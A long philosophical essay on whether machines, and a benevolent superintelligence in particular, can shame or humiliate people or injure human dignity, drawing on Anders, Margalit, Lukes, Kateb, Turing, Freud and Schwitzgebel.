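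A defender of the theory can repair it by deciding in advance how hidden shame would differ from no shame at all, since the two may look the same in one situation but differ in another. A person hiding shame before a machine would be expected to avoid it even when nobody is watching. Being outdone would be expected to hurt him more in work he takes pride in than in a task he never cared about, and he would be expected to feel better beside a clumsy machine than beside an excellent one. Psychologists can test these predictions in experiments. If he behaves the same way in all these situations and talks easily about losing to the machine, it is reasonable to conclude that he is not ashamed.

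Anders's analysis of shame requires the ashamed person to accept the standard he fails to meet. A mechanic who admires a lathe but never measures himself against it should therefore feel no shame. The most damaging finding for Anders would be that many people measure themselves against a machine, fall short, and show no signs of shame, even in private.

In his introduction, Anders also offers a simpler reason for people's silence, which is easier to test. He writes that nothing discredits a man as quickly as the suspicion that he is a critic of machines, in Detroit and Peking alike. When he spoke at a conference about the effects of the flood of images, someone called him a "romantic reactionary". If people keep quiet for fear of seeming backward, they should admit to more when they can answer anonymously.

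### General MacArthur and the "electric brain"

Most of the people in the essay are anonymous. Anders's example of the shaming of a human being as an identifiable historical event is Douglas MacArthur, the American general who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. According to Anders, MacArthur proposed measures at the start of the conflict that could have set off a third world war, and the authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to a computer, an "electric brain". Anders insists that they had no particular reason to distrust MacArthur's intelligence, but they wanted an objective answer and his brain was merely human.

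In Anders's telling, they fed the machine data about the American economy and the enemy's. It could process only quantities, so they entered deaths and devastated countries as items of profit or loss and left out whether the war would be just. After a few seconds the machine calculated that the war would be a losing business. MacArthur's military career was over, and he became president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that MacArthur took the job for revenge, because he could at last give orders to machines. In a note Anders imagines the revenge failing, since MacArthur would have found he could not run the company without consulting them.

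Parts of Anders's story about General MacArthur are true. Simpson (1966), in *The Decision to Dismiss General MacArthur*, records that President Truman, whom Anders leaves out, dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 from four military posts, including the command in Korea. The detail about office machines also has a basis. According to TIME's *The MacArthur Hearing*, the president of Remington Rand, an office-machine maker, had offered MacArthur a job, reportedly at $100,000.

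The computer's part in the decision is unconfirmed. Anders treats the general's proposals and his loss of authority as common knowledge, but he gives no source for the electric brain. He may have drawn on news of a real machine. According to Ghosts of DC's *Washington's First AI Panic Happened in 1950* (2026), the National Bureau of Standards in Washington had a new computer called SEAC, which a newspaper described as an "electronic cerebrum". The air force used it to plan budgets, and a general said it could do in days what had taken his staff years. Rumour could easily have turned a military planning computer into one that ruled on a war, but this is only a guess.

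There is also a small reason for doubt. Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) describes a warning that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published in 1960 about machines programmed to press the button in a nuclear war. Wiener presented the situation as hypothetical. If he had heard that a computer had already decided whether to risk a world war, he would have had good reason to mention it.

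Even if the story were accurate, it would be weak evidence for Promethean shame. Anders infers MacArthur's shame from his choice of job, but concedes that the job may simply have been the best offer and leaves open whether his explanation has crossed into "philosophy fiction". The president's public dismissal of MacArthur was also reason enough for him to feel humiliated, even if no computer had been involved. Anders himself complains that the people who consulted the machine were not ashamed.

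The story is more useful as an imaginary case of handing over a decision. Anders says that people then give up their authority to settle their own problems and lose sight of any part of a problem that nobody can calculate. The second loss could happen without a computer, for example in a hospital that ranked patients by a score and whose staff stopped asking about anything the score left out.

### Machines or their owners

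T., the patient, the instructor, the pilot and MacArthur were all in the United States, the richest capitalist country of the time, yet Anders does not trace their troubles to capitalism. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects to this from a socialist point of view. He points out that Anders attributes the shame to mechanisation, and asks where competition, the accumulation of capital, and how capital shapes technology to suit its needs fit into this account. He suggests that Anders may be guilty of "fetishism of technology", roughly, crediting machines with a power that comes from the social relations behind them.

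Suppose a packer cannot keep up with a conveyor belt. On Anders's account, she judges her body by the belt's standard and finds it inadequate. Dawsey would ask who set the speed. A manager set it, under pressure from owners who were competing with other firms. At half that speed, she could have kept up and would have had no reason to feel ashamed.

Dawsey also asks who would fight the causes of the shame. If it afflicts everyone regardless of class, no group has a special reason to do so. Anders even called the workplace, where Marxists had hoped workers would learn solidarity, the birthplace of the conformist.

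Anders expected criticism of this kind. In his introduction he says that the problem affects all classes and continents and is the same on both sides of the Iron Curtain. He asks what technology does to people, regardless of how Washington or Moscow uses it. A follower of Anders could add that a change of ownership would not help T., who was ashamed of having been born.

Anders's claim about both sides of the Iron Curtain needs evidence from the Eastern side, but his cases of shame are American. He comes closest to justifying this in a note about American funerals, where undertakers put makeup on the dead and cemeteries advertise their pleasant views. He links these customs to the country's advanced industry and supposes that everyone else will come to share the same attitude to death. This is another forecast, and it is no substitute for comparing the two sides.

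Some of Anders's details even favour Dawsey. In another note, Anders reports that firms buy the patents for almost indestructible razor blades and keep them off the market, because a blade that never wore out would end the trade in blades. Someone who feels small in a shopping street full of things she cannot afford feels that way because she is short of money, which has little to do with having been born.

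Studying people who work with the same machines but own the firm and set the pace themselves would help test Dawsey's explanation. If they too came to think of their bodies as faulty, his explanation would be weaker. For now, Dawsey explains better than Anders why the packer falls behind, but Anders may still be right about why she blames her hands and not the manager.

### From precise machines to AI

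Readers of the new English translation disagree about how much updating Anders needs. Dawsey quotes its translator, Christopher John Müller, who finds in Anders's voice "an immediacy that requires no supplementary commentary". Dawsey himself thinks nobody can take Anders's relevance for granted. He asks whether AI has outpaced people's moral and imaginative capacities. That question is about the Promethean gap, and people can fall behind their inventions in this way without feeling ashamed.

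A reviewer in Public Discourse applied both ideas to AI in March 2026. The review opens with a two-day summit where technologists spoke on the first day but had all left by the second, when religious leaders and philosophers were due to speak. The reviewer, who heard this from a friend, sees it as an example of the gap, because the technologists' innovations run ahead of any moral vision that might restrain them. The reviewer also thinks that AI and transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, make people anxious about being inferior to their creations and ashamed of how small they have become.

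The reviewer traces shame to a conflict between knowing oneself as a person and finding oneself reduced to a thing, which is the old complaint about reification. Anders described a different shame, since T. would have liked to be a thing. The review also contains no example of anyone feeling ashamed in front of an AI system. The technologists who went home early do not sound ashamed, unless one follows Anders in treating brazenness as a disguise for shame. The reviewer's better point is that Anders lacks a standard for deciding which technologies degrade people. The reviewer proposes a Christian account of human nature as the remedy, but Anders could hardly have accepted it, since he thought that science had left people in a morally indifferent world.

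AI also differs from the machines at the exhibition, which impressed T. by their accuracy. A chatbot can write a fluent essay and cite a source that doesn't exist. Power blamed the unreliable human when the hydrogen bomb missed its target, but a lawyer must check a chatbot's references because the program is unreliable. She may feel inferior to the chatbot when she reads its prose and superior to it a minute later.

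People have taken comfort in the failures of machines before. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Hong describes how the critic Lewis Mumford responded to automation with the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on steering his spacecraft by hand when its automatic control began to malfunction. Mumford wanted to spread the message "Let man take over!" Hong argues that over the 1960s, emotions replaced intelligence as what was seen as essential to being human. Unlike T., who condemned himself by the machines' standard, these critics chose another. Much of Hong's evidence comes from books and films, so it shows how writers defended humanity in public, but factory workers may have felt differently.

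T. also envied the machines because engineers had calculated them down to the last detail. But developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on an enormous quantity of human writing, and often cannot explain in detail why it gives a particular answer. Its origins are almost as uncalculated as a birth. The people whose writing went into it could also claim a share in making it, which complicates the reply about the 99 per cent. Yet few of them could find any trace of their own work in its answers, and Anders thought there could be no pride without such a trace.

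His remarks on mass production apply to AI more easily. A company can run many copies of an AI model at once and start another whenever one stops. Anders noted that a light bulb can be "reincarnated" only until its maker stops making that model, and a company can also withdraw an AI model.

Anders joked that the electric brain in the MacArthur story would have got a twisted bowel if anyone had asked it whether a war was just. A chatbot today will usually discuss that question at length. People who consult one can therefore include the moral questions that the officials in the story left out, but they may be more tempted to let the machine settle them.

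A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes than today's systems, so people could no longer console themselves by correcting it. If its developers had trained it as they train current models, it would still not be the kind of machine that T. envied. A person who felt ashamed beside it would more likely be ashamed of their weaker understanding than of having been born.

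## Whether a machine can humiliate anyone

A person can feel ashamed of understanding less than a machine even though nobody has humiliated them. Avishai Margalit defines humiliation in the first chapter of *The Decent Society*, which appeared in Polish as *Upokorzenie* (2020). His definition depends on whether people have a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, whatever they feel. Lukes (1997) points out in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* that Margalit also ignores what the humiliators intend, at least when they act for an institution.

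Since neither side's state of mind settles whether someone has been humiliated, Margalit names three kinds of treatment that count as humiliation. People may treat someone as if she were not human, for instance as an animal or a machine. They may also take away her basic control over her life, or reject her from what he calls the "Family of Man". Lukes doubts that these are all the same wrong. He also notes, as Margalit admits, that it is sometimes right to treat people as machines, as surgeons do when they operate.

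Lukes's more serious objection is that Margalit never explains who decides in disputed cases. Everyone agrees that prison guards who make an inmate crawl have humiliated him. But when people disagree about whether some practice amounts to rejection, a list that includes "rejection" doesn't help them. Margalit would presume in favour of vulnerable minorities' interpretation. Lukes doubts that the vulnerable are always right, because dogmatic beliefs or a passionate temperament make some people quick to take offence. People are bound to disagree in this way about whether superintelligence humiliates anyone.

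### Why nature cannot humiliate

Margalit argues that a sound reason for feeling humiliated must come from something people have done or failed to do. He writes that Richard III, who was so misshapen that even dogs growled at him, had every reason to weep over his fate but no sound reason to feel humiliated, as long as his deformity came from nature. Margalit regards nature as neutral, but he suspects that people who find old age or ugliness humiliating assume that God directs nature and can use it to lower them. A man who says that a chess program humiliated him may be making a similar assumption about the program.

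People build AI models, however, so the models are not part of nature. Margalit allows that living conditions can humiliate if they result from human action or neglect, even when nobody meant harm. Developers therefore cannot escape the charge of humiliation by pointing out that it was the machine that surpassed people, or that their only aim was to cure cancer.

Many conditions that people create humiliate nobody. When engineers build a bridge, the ferryman loses his trade, but the bridge gives him no reason to think himself anyone's inferior. The requirement that humiliation result from human action rules out earthquakes and old age as causes. To show that a particular machine humiliates someone, a critic still has to identify the conduct that gives that person a sound reason to feel humiliated.

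Margalit says that only humans can humiliate, but he is contrasting them with nature and does not consider a machine with a mind. If a system really held people in contempt and showed it, the fact that it wasn't human would be a weak excuse. But the present dispute concerns a benevolent superintelligence, which would presumably not despise the people it served. If one of today's chatbots insults someone, it makes more sense to complain to the company that trained it or to the person who prompted it to be insulting. Anyone who humiliates people in the benevolent case is therefore likely to be human.

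### If nobody can lose their worth

Daniel Statman's doubts about explaining humiliation through dignity raise a problem for Margalit, who uses "self-respect" to mean the honour people grant themselves simply for being human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant held that persons have an absolute dignity. If nobody can lose this dignity, it is unclear how anyone could have a sound reason to think it has been injured. A woman whose supervisor treats her like an animal is still human, and she has excellent reason to keep believing that she is.

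Statman's psychological account avoids the difficulty because it does not require a sound reason. *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* defines humiliation as suffering an actual threat to one's self-respect or an actual fall in it. A machine could probably humiliate people in that sense, since the cause of the fall does not matter, but this would not settle the dignity claim.

Margalit himself raises a similar challenge, which he attributes to the Stoics, the ancient school that taught people to be independent of outward circumstances. On this view, Epictetus, a slave, could be as free in his thoughts as the emperor Marcus Aurelius, and no society can give a rational person a reason to feel humiliated. Margalit's first reply comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought the slave's indifference to his master was really resentment in disguise. Self-respect requires confidence among other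 people, which aristocrats had and slaves did not. This may well be true, but it explains only why people cannot help minding how others treat them, and a Stoic could accept it and still say they are mistaken to mind.

An essay in the Mail & Guardian suggests a better reply. It argues that violations of dignity leave the human essence intact and even presuppose it, as a crime presupposes the law it breaks. A burglar breaks the law against burglary without repealing it. Likewise, a supervisor who acts as if a woman had no equal worth violates that worth without reducing it. She then has good reason to think that he has wronged her, but not that she is worth less.

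The reply also makes sense of what victims of terrible abuse report. Manfred Nowak interviewed many of them as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on Torture. In his foreword to *Humiliation, Degradation, Dehumanization* (edited by Kaufmann, Kuch and colleagues, 2011), he writes that absolute powerlessness makes them feel they have lost their dignity and humanity. If the reply is right, they still have their dignity and humanity, but they are correct that somebody treated them as if they did not.

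The reply preserves Margalit's definition by locating the injury in conduct that denies a person's worth. This is a problem for those who think that a superior machine would injure human dignity, because a machine does not deny a person's worth by being better than her at mathematics.

### A proof, a joke and a rule

Suppose a mathematician has worked on one conjecture for ten years, and an AI model proves it in an afternoon. Her colleagues check the proof and find no mistake. She has lost the result she hoped to be known for, and her opinion of her own talent may fall a long way. But nobody has humiliated her. The developers had never heard of her, and she would have lost just as much if a student in another country had found the proof. The loss affects her self-esteem but not her self-respect, in the sense of equal worth, which never depended on her finding the proof first.

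The psychiatrist Burton (2014), in *Why Humiliation Is Worse Than Death*, defines humiliation less strictly than Margalit does, as the public failure of a person's status claims. If the mathematician had told journalists for years that only she could settle the conjecture, then by this definition the proof would humiliate her. But Burton also distinguishes between disputing people's claims and denying their standing to make any, and he connects humiliation with denying that standing, which leaves a person voiceless. The proof only refutes her claim. She can still call the argument ugly at the next seminar and expect the others to listen.

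Now suppose the developer presents the proof at a conference. He shows her photograph next to the model's running time and asks what she has been doing all these years. The audience laughs. This time the developer has humiliated her, using the model as a prop. He could have reported the running time without mentioning her, but he invited the audience to treat a decade of her life as a joke. That gives her a sound reason to think he has injured her self-respect as well as her self-esteem.

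Whether she feels humiliated or merely furious may depend on how much of the joke she believes. *The paradox of humiliation*, a psychological study, describes humiliation as accepting an unjust devaluation of oneself. In one of its experiments, participants read about a professor who demeaned a student's work, and the researchers measured humiliation separately from anger, shame and embarrassment. A mathematician who dismissed the developer as a boor would not have accepted the devaluation. But his contempt is harder to shrug off because the model really was faster, so the machine can make an insult more painful even though it did not deliver it.

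In the last version, the mathematician's institute decides that models will make all decisions about research from now on, including which problems to study, which results to publish and who gets funding. The director tells the staff in a courteous letter. Margalit distinguishes a civilised society, in which people do not humiliate one another, from a decent one, in which institutions do not humiliate people. In the introduction to his book, published in German as *Politik der Würde* (1996), he says one could call communist Czechoslovakia fairly civilised but not very decent, and imagine the Czech Republic as fairly decent but not very civilised. By this distinction, the developer's joke was uncivilised, and the institute may be failing to be decent even though the director's letter was polite.

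Lukes's idea of "ascriptive humiliation" helps to explain how. He means mistreating people for what they are rather than what they do, in a setting where others have power over them. The institute excludes the mathematician because she is human, without looking at her record, so nothing she does could get her vote back.

The director can reply that Lukes was writing about unjust exclusion, as when an employer turns down a black applicant out of prejudice. The institute's rule rests on an accurate comparison. If the staff regularly funded hopeless projects while patients waited for treatments, leaving the choices to a better judge would be no more insulting than keeping visitors from taking part in surgery.

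That is a good defence of part of the rule. A model may be able to judge far better than she can which method will solve a problem. But decisions about research also include what the institute should be for, and whether its staff should spend their lives on questions that bore them. She shouldn't lose her say in these decisions because she is worse at predicting which conjecture will be settled next. When the board removes people from them too, it treats the mathematician as someone whose purposes don't count, which does affect her self-respect. Margalit would add that losing control can also humiliate symbolically, because it expresses the victim's subordination.

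The board could repair most of the damage without turning off the model. It could let the model choose the methods, keep people in charge of the aims, and give the mathematician a way to appeal. She would still have less status than before the model arrived, but she would have a say. Since the board made the rule and can change it, it was the board that humiliated her.

### Building it without asking

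The mathematician might object that this excuses the model's builders too easily. Even if they never mocked her, they decided without asking her to build a machine no human could match. This is the strongest argument for counting superintelligence as humiliating under Margalit's definition. Having a weaker mind than some other being sounds like bad luck, as in Richard III's case, but not if a few companies chose it for everybody and the rest of humanity learned of the choice from the news.

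Good intentions would not necessarily excuse the builders. An encyclopedia entry on *Humiliation* observes that help can humiliate even when the helper is benevolent and nobody means any harm. Margalit calls paternalism especially humiliating because it treats people as immature while claiming to speak for their true interests. A founder who says the public will thank him once his system has cured them is deciding for adults as a parent would for a small child.

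Margalit's discussion of anarchism helps in judging this complaint. He imagines an anarchist who thinks only a person's direct and explicit consent can justify an institution's power over them. By this standard, every permanent government humiliates its citizens, even a representative democracy. Margalit answers that people are social beings who cannot live without institutions, and that nothing human life requires can be humiliating merely because it exists. He adds that institutions people could do without have some potential to humiliate. The builders of a superintelligence cannot claim the exemption for necessary institutions, since people have always lived without superintelligence.

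But if building something without everyone's consent humiliates them, then the inventors of the printing press, the railway and the internet humiliated most of the world. Anyone who makes the complaint has to explain what is different this time. The best answer is probably that the step is permanent, affects everyone's position, and leaves people no way to opt out. Builders who take it without asking treat the judgement of billions of adults as not worth having, on a question that concerns those adults as much as it concerns the builders. The institute treated the mathematician in a similar way.

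Put like this, the complaint has some force, but it is about how the builders made the decision. They would commit the same wrong if they forced a permanent system on everyone, even one no cleverer than a good civil servant. If they held a fair vote and the public chose superintelligence, the wrong would largely disappear, even though humanity would still be surpassed. The losing side would have good reason to be unhappy, but nobody would have treated their judgement as worthless, because their votes counted equally. The consent argument therefore shows that developers could humiliate people by the way they introduce a superintelligence, but not that being surpassed is itself humiliating.

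### A robot in the bathroom

The question of who lowers whom also arises in care homes. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed the ethical concerns raised in 43 publications on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. One concern was degradation, since an elderly person might feel humiliated if somebody assigned a robot instead of a human caregiver to help with personal tasks. It could seem that others considered the person less worthy of human care and attention.

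This worry is reasonable but largely unmeasured. Only four of the 43 publications raised it, and only one of those reported an empirical study. The researchers discussed their list with six experts in philosophy and technology ethics, none of whom took part as a care recipient. On the experts' advice, they moved the concern from "honour" to "dignity". That seems right, because a woman who wants a human being to wash her is not asking for high rank.

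If someone is given a robot because she is thought less worthy of human care, the slight can come only from whoever assigned it. Suppose a care home gives human carers to residents whose families pay extra and robots to everyone else. A woman on the cheaper plan has a sound reason to feel humiliated when the robot lifts her out of the bath, however gently. In the next room, a retired engineer uses the same model because he asked for it. He hated having strangers see him undressed. Abbo and colleagues also record such advantages: a robot can make people less dependent on others, and users can be frank with a machine that does not judge them. If the robot itself were degrading, it would degrade the engineer too.

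The woman may also dislike the feel of the machine, or miss the ten minutes of gossip she used to get with her bath. These are real losses, but nobody insults her by causing them. And if the home gave everyone robots because it could find no carers to hire, the manager would not have slighted anyone. Margalit's definition would still let us blame others, such as officials who let the shortage develop through neglect, since he counts omissions as well as acts.

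### Humiliation that does not fit

The mathematician's humiliation at the developer's joke is fitting, because he attacked her standing in front of others. If she feels equally humiliated by the proof alone, the feeling is mistaken, because a piece of mathematics is not an attack on her worth. Disappointment would be fitting, and grief for the ten years might be too.

Conversely, people may not feel humiliated even when they have reason to. Lukes mentions that Jews in the Diaspora had subtle ways of avoiding feelings of humiliation, which did not excuse their tormentors. A young researcher who joined the institute long after it adopted its rule might never have expected a say and might not miss one, but her contentment would not show that the rule was decent.

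Unfitting humiliation still hurts, just as fear of a harmless spider is still unpleasant. The mathematician may sleep badly, avoid her friends and give up a subject she loved because of a proof that wronged nobody. That would make her life worse, which supports the welfare claim but not the dignity claim.

How much worse may depend on the people around her. The philosopher James Laing argues that the most straightforward explanations of why humiliation harms people fall short. He thinks the most promising explanation is based on social animals' need for connection with each other. His example comes from Marcel Proust, whose narrator watches an actress publicly humiliate a young singer at the singer's debut, on which she had staked her family's future.

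If Laing is right, colleagues can spare the mathematician much of the harm by continuing to ask what she thinks. But they may gradually stop, because the model gives better answers and is available at midnight. None of them would be treating her badly or owe her an apology, since nobody has a duty to consult the second-best source. She would still lose their company, and anyone weighing the harms of a superintelligence against its cures would have to count that loss.

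## The argument from lost rank and the reply that it is vanity

The mathematician whose colleagues stop consulting her loses their company, although nobody insults her. Some people would say that she has also suffered a deeper injury, which she shares with everyone else, because humanity used to be the cleverest kind of being on Earth and no longer is. On this view, a superintelligence lowers people simply by existing, however tactfully its builders behave. The argument has three premises:

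1. Human dignity rests partly on humanity's being the most capable kind of mind.
2. A superintelligence would permanently end humanity's place as the most capable kind of mind.
3. Permanently ending something on which dignity rests injures that dignity.

The argument from lost rank implies that even a benevolent superintelligence would injure human dignity. Critics reply that the injury would be to vanity rather than dignity. A person who wants to be first for no further reason is vain, and the critics see no reason to judge a species more kindly.

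The second premise is true by stipulation here. The third is less obvious than it looks, because people often lose the basis of an honour without suffering an injury. A chess champion holds her title because she beats everyone else, and a challenger who beats her takes it fairly. A defender of the argument has to explain why humanity's rank is more like a person's good name than a title. Most of the dispute, though, concerns the first premise.

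### Kateb on the stature of the species

The political theorist George Kateb has written perhaps the fullest defence of the idea that humanity outranks other species. In *Human Dignity*, Kateb (2011) summarises his book of the same name as a defence of the equal status of individuals and the superior stature of the species.

Kateb thinks humanity is the highest species because it is the only one that is not wholly part of nature. He would be a natural ally of the rank argument only if he ranked species by intelligence instead. He starts from language, which lets people build and rebuild a second world beside the natural one. He argues that this ability partly frees people from natural causation. They create things that don't help them adapt, and nobody can reliably predict what they will do next.

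Intelligence would be an awkward basis for Kateb's view in any case. Doomen (2012), in *Book review of Human Dignity, George Kateb*, points out that a test of reason would either exclude people with severe cognitive impairments or admit any animals that outperform them, and Kateb can accept neither result. Doomen adds that being unique does not make a species higher, since nobody ranks bats above all other species for being the only mammals that truly fly.

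On Kateb's account, the threat to human stature would come from another being that was only partly natural. An AI system that used language as freely as people do would end humanity's uniqueness even if it were no brighter than the average adult, but a system that proved every theorem and lacked freedom in Kateb's sense would not threaten human stature. He could also argue that AI models belong to the second world that people have built, in which case they would add to human stature as cathedrals do.

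A superintelligence would cause more trouble for the task Kateb gives humanity. He wants people to be stewards of nature who preserve what they can of it, learn the truth about it, and wonder at it. He calls this role tenable on the assumption that the human mind is the only one in the universe, or that humans and any other minds cannot reach each other. Anyone with a phone might be able to reach a superintelligence, and it might look after the forests and understand the stars better than any human. Even so, it is hard to see why a good steward would mind, since a forester devoted to the forest should be glad when someone arrives who can save more of it. Debes (2011), in *Human Dignity*, a review of the book, quotes Kateb's own claim that devotion to nature "removes the taint of self-worship" from human stature.

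Kateb also leaves it unclear whether a loss of stature would wrong anyone. He calls dignity an "existential" value, which concerns who people are, and separates it from morality, which concerns suffering. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity*, he would not call the drugged and contented society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* immoral, though he would find it deeply flawed. A defender of the rank argument could say the same about life beside a benevolent superintelligence. Debes rejects such a narrow view of morality and counts injuries to dignity as moral harms. But Debes's example is slavery and Kateb's is killing, both of which people do to other people, and neither example shows that being surpassed does comparable harm.

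### Turing's joke and Turing's rats

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the worry about rank twice. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) considered what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He traced the objection to a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they are bound to be, since then they could never lose their commanding position. He thought the objection too weak to need refuting and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps sought in the transmigration of souls.

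Turing was right to dismiss the objection he described, because something can be dreadful and still be possible. But defenders of the rank argument accept that machines could outthink people and conclude that this would be bad, so Turing's joke does not answer them.

A year later, Turing (1951) took a different tone in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC Third Programme. He told listeners that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moment, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which few would deny in theory. People have stopped worrying about that because they have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing them become much cleverer.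 Turing thought that if thinking machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which was close enough to cause anxiety. He refused to offer the usual comfort that no machine could ever imitate some particular human trait, because he did not believe in any such limit.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing classes this dislike among "irrational arguments", and it is an irrational reason for denying that machines could think. He never asks whether the humbled feeling would be fitting, but his example of rats helps to answer that question. If rats evolved into better mathematicians than people, nobody would have built them or decided anything, so on Margalit's definition nobody would have humiliated anyone. Yet humanity would have lost the same rank as it would to machines. A reader who thinks that brilliant rats would be alarming or marvellous, but no affront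 to human dignity, should doubt that rank matters to dignity. The example also separates the rank argument from Promethean shame, since humans did not make the rats.

Turing suggested in 1950 that the wish for human superiority is likely to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. If he was right, people who write about human dignity may be a poor guide to how much everyone else would mind being surpassed.

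### After Copernicus and Darwin

Sigmund Freud had already written in his lectures that science had inflicted on humanity "two great outrages upon its naive self-love", a passage Mounk quotes in *The Third Humbling of Humanity*. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from animals. Freud thought psychoanalysis had delivered a third and more bitter blow by showing that people are not even masters of their own minds.

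Several writers have added AI to Freud's list of insults to humanity. A theologian in Worldcrunch calls it the "intellectual" insult. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr call it a "metaphysical humiliation" because people would have to see themselves as part of a continuum with AI and no longer as the crown of creation. Mounk counts AI as the third insult because he thinks later research has discredited Freud's theory. The theologian writes that humanity coped quite well with Freud's three insults, and Mounk expects people to come to terms with AI as they did with their animal origins, although this blow could be the most severe yet.

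The comparison breaks down because Copernicus and Darwin exposed false beliefs. The Earth had never been at the centre, so people who learned this lost only an opinion about their position. But humans really have been the most capable minds on Earth, and a superintelligence would end that. Its creation would also be somebody's decision. Developers can decline to build a superintelligence, whereas Copernicus could not have put the Earth at the centre by staying quiet.

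This answer weakens the comfort without removing it. People recover from real losses too, such as the death of a husband or the end of a career, so humanity might recover from this one. But Freud's examples cannot show that it would, because there are very few of them and the first may not have hurt in the way he supposed. In the older picture of the universe the centre was also the bottom, and Galileo promoted the idea of a moving Earth partly by denying that the Earth was where the universe's refuse collects. Even if people did come to feel better, the loss would remain, as it does for a widow who is happy again.

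Freud's list is more useful as evidence against the first premise. Many people once thought that human worth depended on a special place in creation. Most educated people stopped believing in that special place, but the idea of equal human worth survived. The United Nations proclaimed the dignity of every human being in 1948, nearly ninety years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. If people were wrong then about what their dignity rested on, those who now rest it on intelligence may be wrong too.

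The theologian also considers three ways to soften the insult: calling the technology "co-intelligence", questioning whether it is intelligent at all, and emphasising that humans have artistic, personal and moral intelligences. She doubts that any of them will be enough. She imagines being terrified of dying, with a partner too upset to help, and getting advice from an AI assistant that felt caring. She wonders whether it would matter then what she called the assistant. These remedies would help even less with a superintelligence, which would surpass people at practically every intellectual task, whatever they called it.

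### Minds above humanity

Many people have never believed that humans were the highest minds. *Copilot's Artistic Depiction of a Future with Superintelligence* (2026), a Columbia University blog post, observes that in some religious traditions God is the ultimate superintelligence. Medieval Christians also placed nine orders of angels between themselves and God. They did not conclude that humans lacked dignity. Many of them based human dignity on the belief that God, who surpassed humans, had made them in his image.

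Belief in God is a serious problem for the first premise. If the existence of a greater mind injured human dignity, God would have injured it from the beginning, and hardly any believer has thought so. The problem remains even if God does not exist, because believers still show that a person can accept both a vastly greater mind and her own dignity without contradiction.

A defender could limit the premise to minds on Earth, as Kateb does, but would then have to explain why location matters. A better answer is that God differs from a superintelligence in other ways. Believers think that God made them and loves them, so his greatness supports their worth, whereas humans would have made the superintelligence. Angels also don't take people's jobs or correct their essays. These differences in origin and daily contact could well affect how people feel, but God would still rank higher than any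 machine. Someone who could live contentedly below God but not below a superintelligence must be objecting to something other than being lower, perhaps to depending on the machine or being in its power.

### If greater minds counted for more

Humans have equal standing whatever their abilities. A hospital should not give a physicist's life more weight than a cleaner's, and the birth of a genius does not lower the standing of the other babies on the ward. If a cleverer human does not reduce anyone's dignity, it is unclear how a cleverer machine could.

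The defender may reply that ability matters between species but not within one. Most people think a human life counts for more than a frog's, and the difference between their minds seems to be part of the reason. But this reply can also be used against humans. A reviewer in Commonweal asks a similar question about Kateb: if dignity comes from the capacity for self-reflective thought and agency, do people who excel at these have more dignity?

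*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites Shelly Kagan's hierarchical account, on which beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have higher moral value. It also reports that Nicholas Agar and, separately, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a troubling consequence. Conscious machines with superhuman moral status could have a legitimate claim to scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

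In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being could matter more than a human. It might have far more of something that already counts morally, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish. It might have a capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of following an ethical rule. Or it might be impossible to count. If it can split into a hundred copies and merge again, the principle that each person counts once does not settle how much weight it should get.

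Schwitzgebel also gives a good reason to doubt that more of a familiar capacity raises anyone's moral standing. People with intense joys and sorrows do not deserve more consideration than people with steady moods, and more rational people do not deserve more than less rational ones. There may be a threshold above which everyone has full and equal moral standing. People with severe cognitive disabilities would also have this standing, either because they are above the threshold or for a more complicated reason, such as belonging to humanity. A superintelligence would then be equal to humans in moral standing, however far above the threshold it was. Schwitzgebel leaves two exceptions open. The superintelligence might have so much more of the capacity that it differed in kind, or it might deserve more weight in practice despite having equal formal status.

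On the threshold view, a superintelligence changes nobody's standing. If greater minds count for more instead, humans would no longer matter most, and a rescuer with one place left in the boat might have to give it to the machine. That would be terrible to learn, but humans would still matter exactly as much as before. A frog's life did not lose value when the first humans appeared, although frogs have fared worse since. And if the machine really deserved the place, the rescuer would wrong nobody by giving the machine the place.

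A superintelligence might also have no moral standing. A system could outthink everyone yet experience nothing and have no interests, in which case switching it off would not harm it. Humans would then have lost first place in ability but kept it in moral importance.

A defender could fall back on a more practical worry. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, people will have to reinterpret the moral and legal orders that presuppose its uniqueness. A judge who thinks people have rights because they are the most intelligent beings might protect people less once they no longer are. The worry is reasonable, but her theory was already wrong, since it never explained why people with severe cognitive disabilities have rights, and she needs a better one whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

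### People who were never first

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offers a more down-to-earth reply in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Discussing whether activities would still have meaning if an AI system could do them better, he writes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and that this does not seem to bother them much. He later described the essay, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as laying out a dream in which people had addressed the risks and powerful AI raised everyone's quality of life.

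This reply to the rank argument works well if only one superior mind arrives. Suppose someone ranks all 8 billion people by general mental ability, and Ana is at the 60th percentile, so she outranks 4.8 billion of them. One superintelligence moves her down a single place, which barely changes her percentile.

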